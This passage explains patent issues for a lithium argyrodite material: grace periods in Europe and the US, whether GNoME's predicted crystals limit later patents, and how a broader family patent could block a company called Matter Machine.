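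In Europe, an inventor who publicly describes a material before filing a patent application generally loses the right to patent it, while the US allows a one-year grace period. Li7Si2S7I appeared in a journal in 2024, so a European patent on it is possible only if somebody applied before then. The university has a team that helps its academics file patents and negotiate licences, according to the University of Liverpool's *Spin out secures £300k to develop new indoor air pollution technology* (2020). Patent offices publish most applications after 18 months, so any that predate the paper should now be public, but the funding announcement mentions none.

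Other people's publications are also a problem, because it isn't settled how far GNoME's list of 381,000 predicted crystals limits later patents. A prediction alone doesn't include a method for making the crystal, so the first person to make it may still be able to patent it. But a competitor could argue that the prediction made the material obvious.

Even a valid patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention. If Matter Machine patents an improved argyrodite but someone else holds a patent covering the whole family, Matter Machine can't sell the improved version without that owner's permission.
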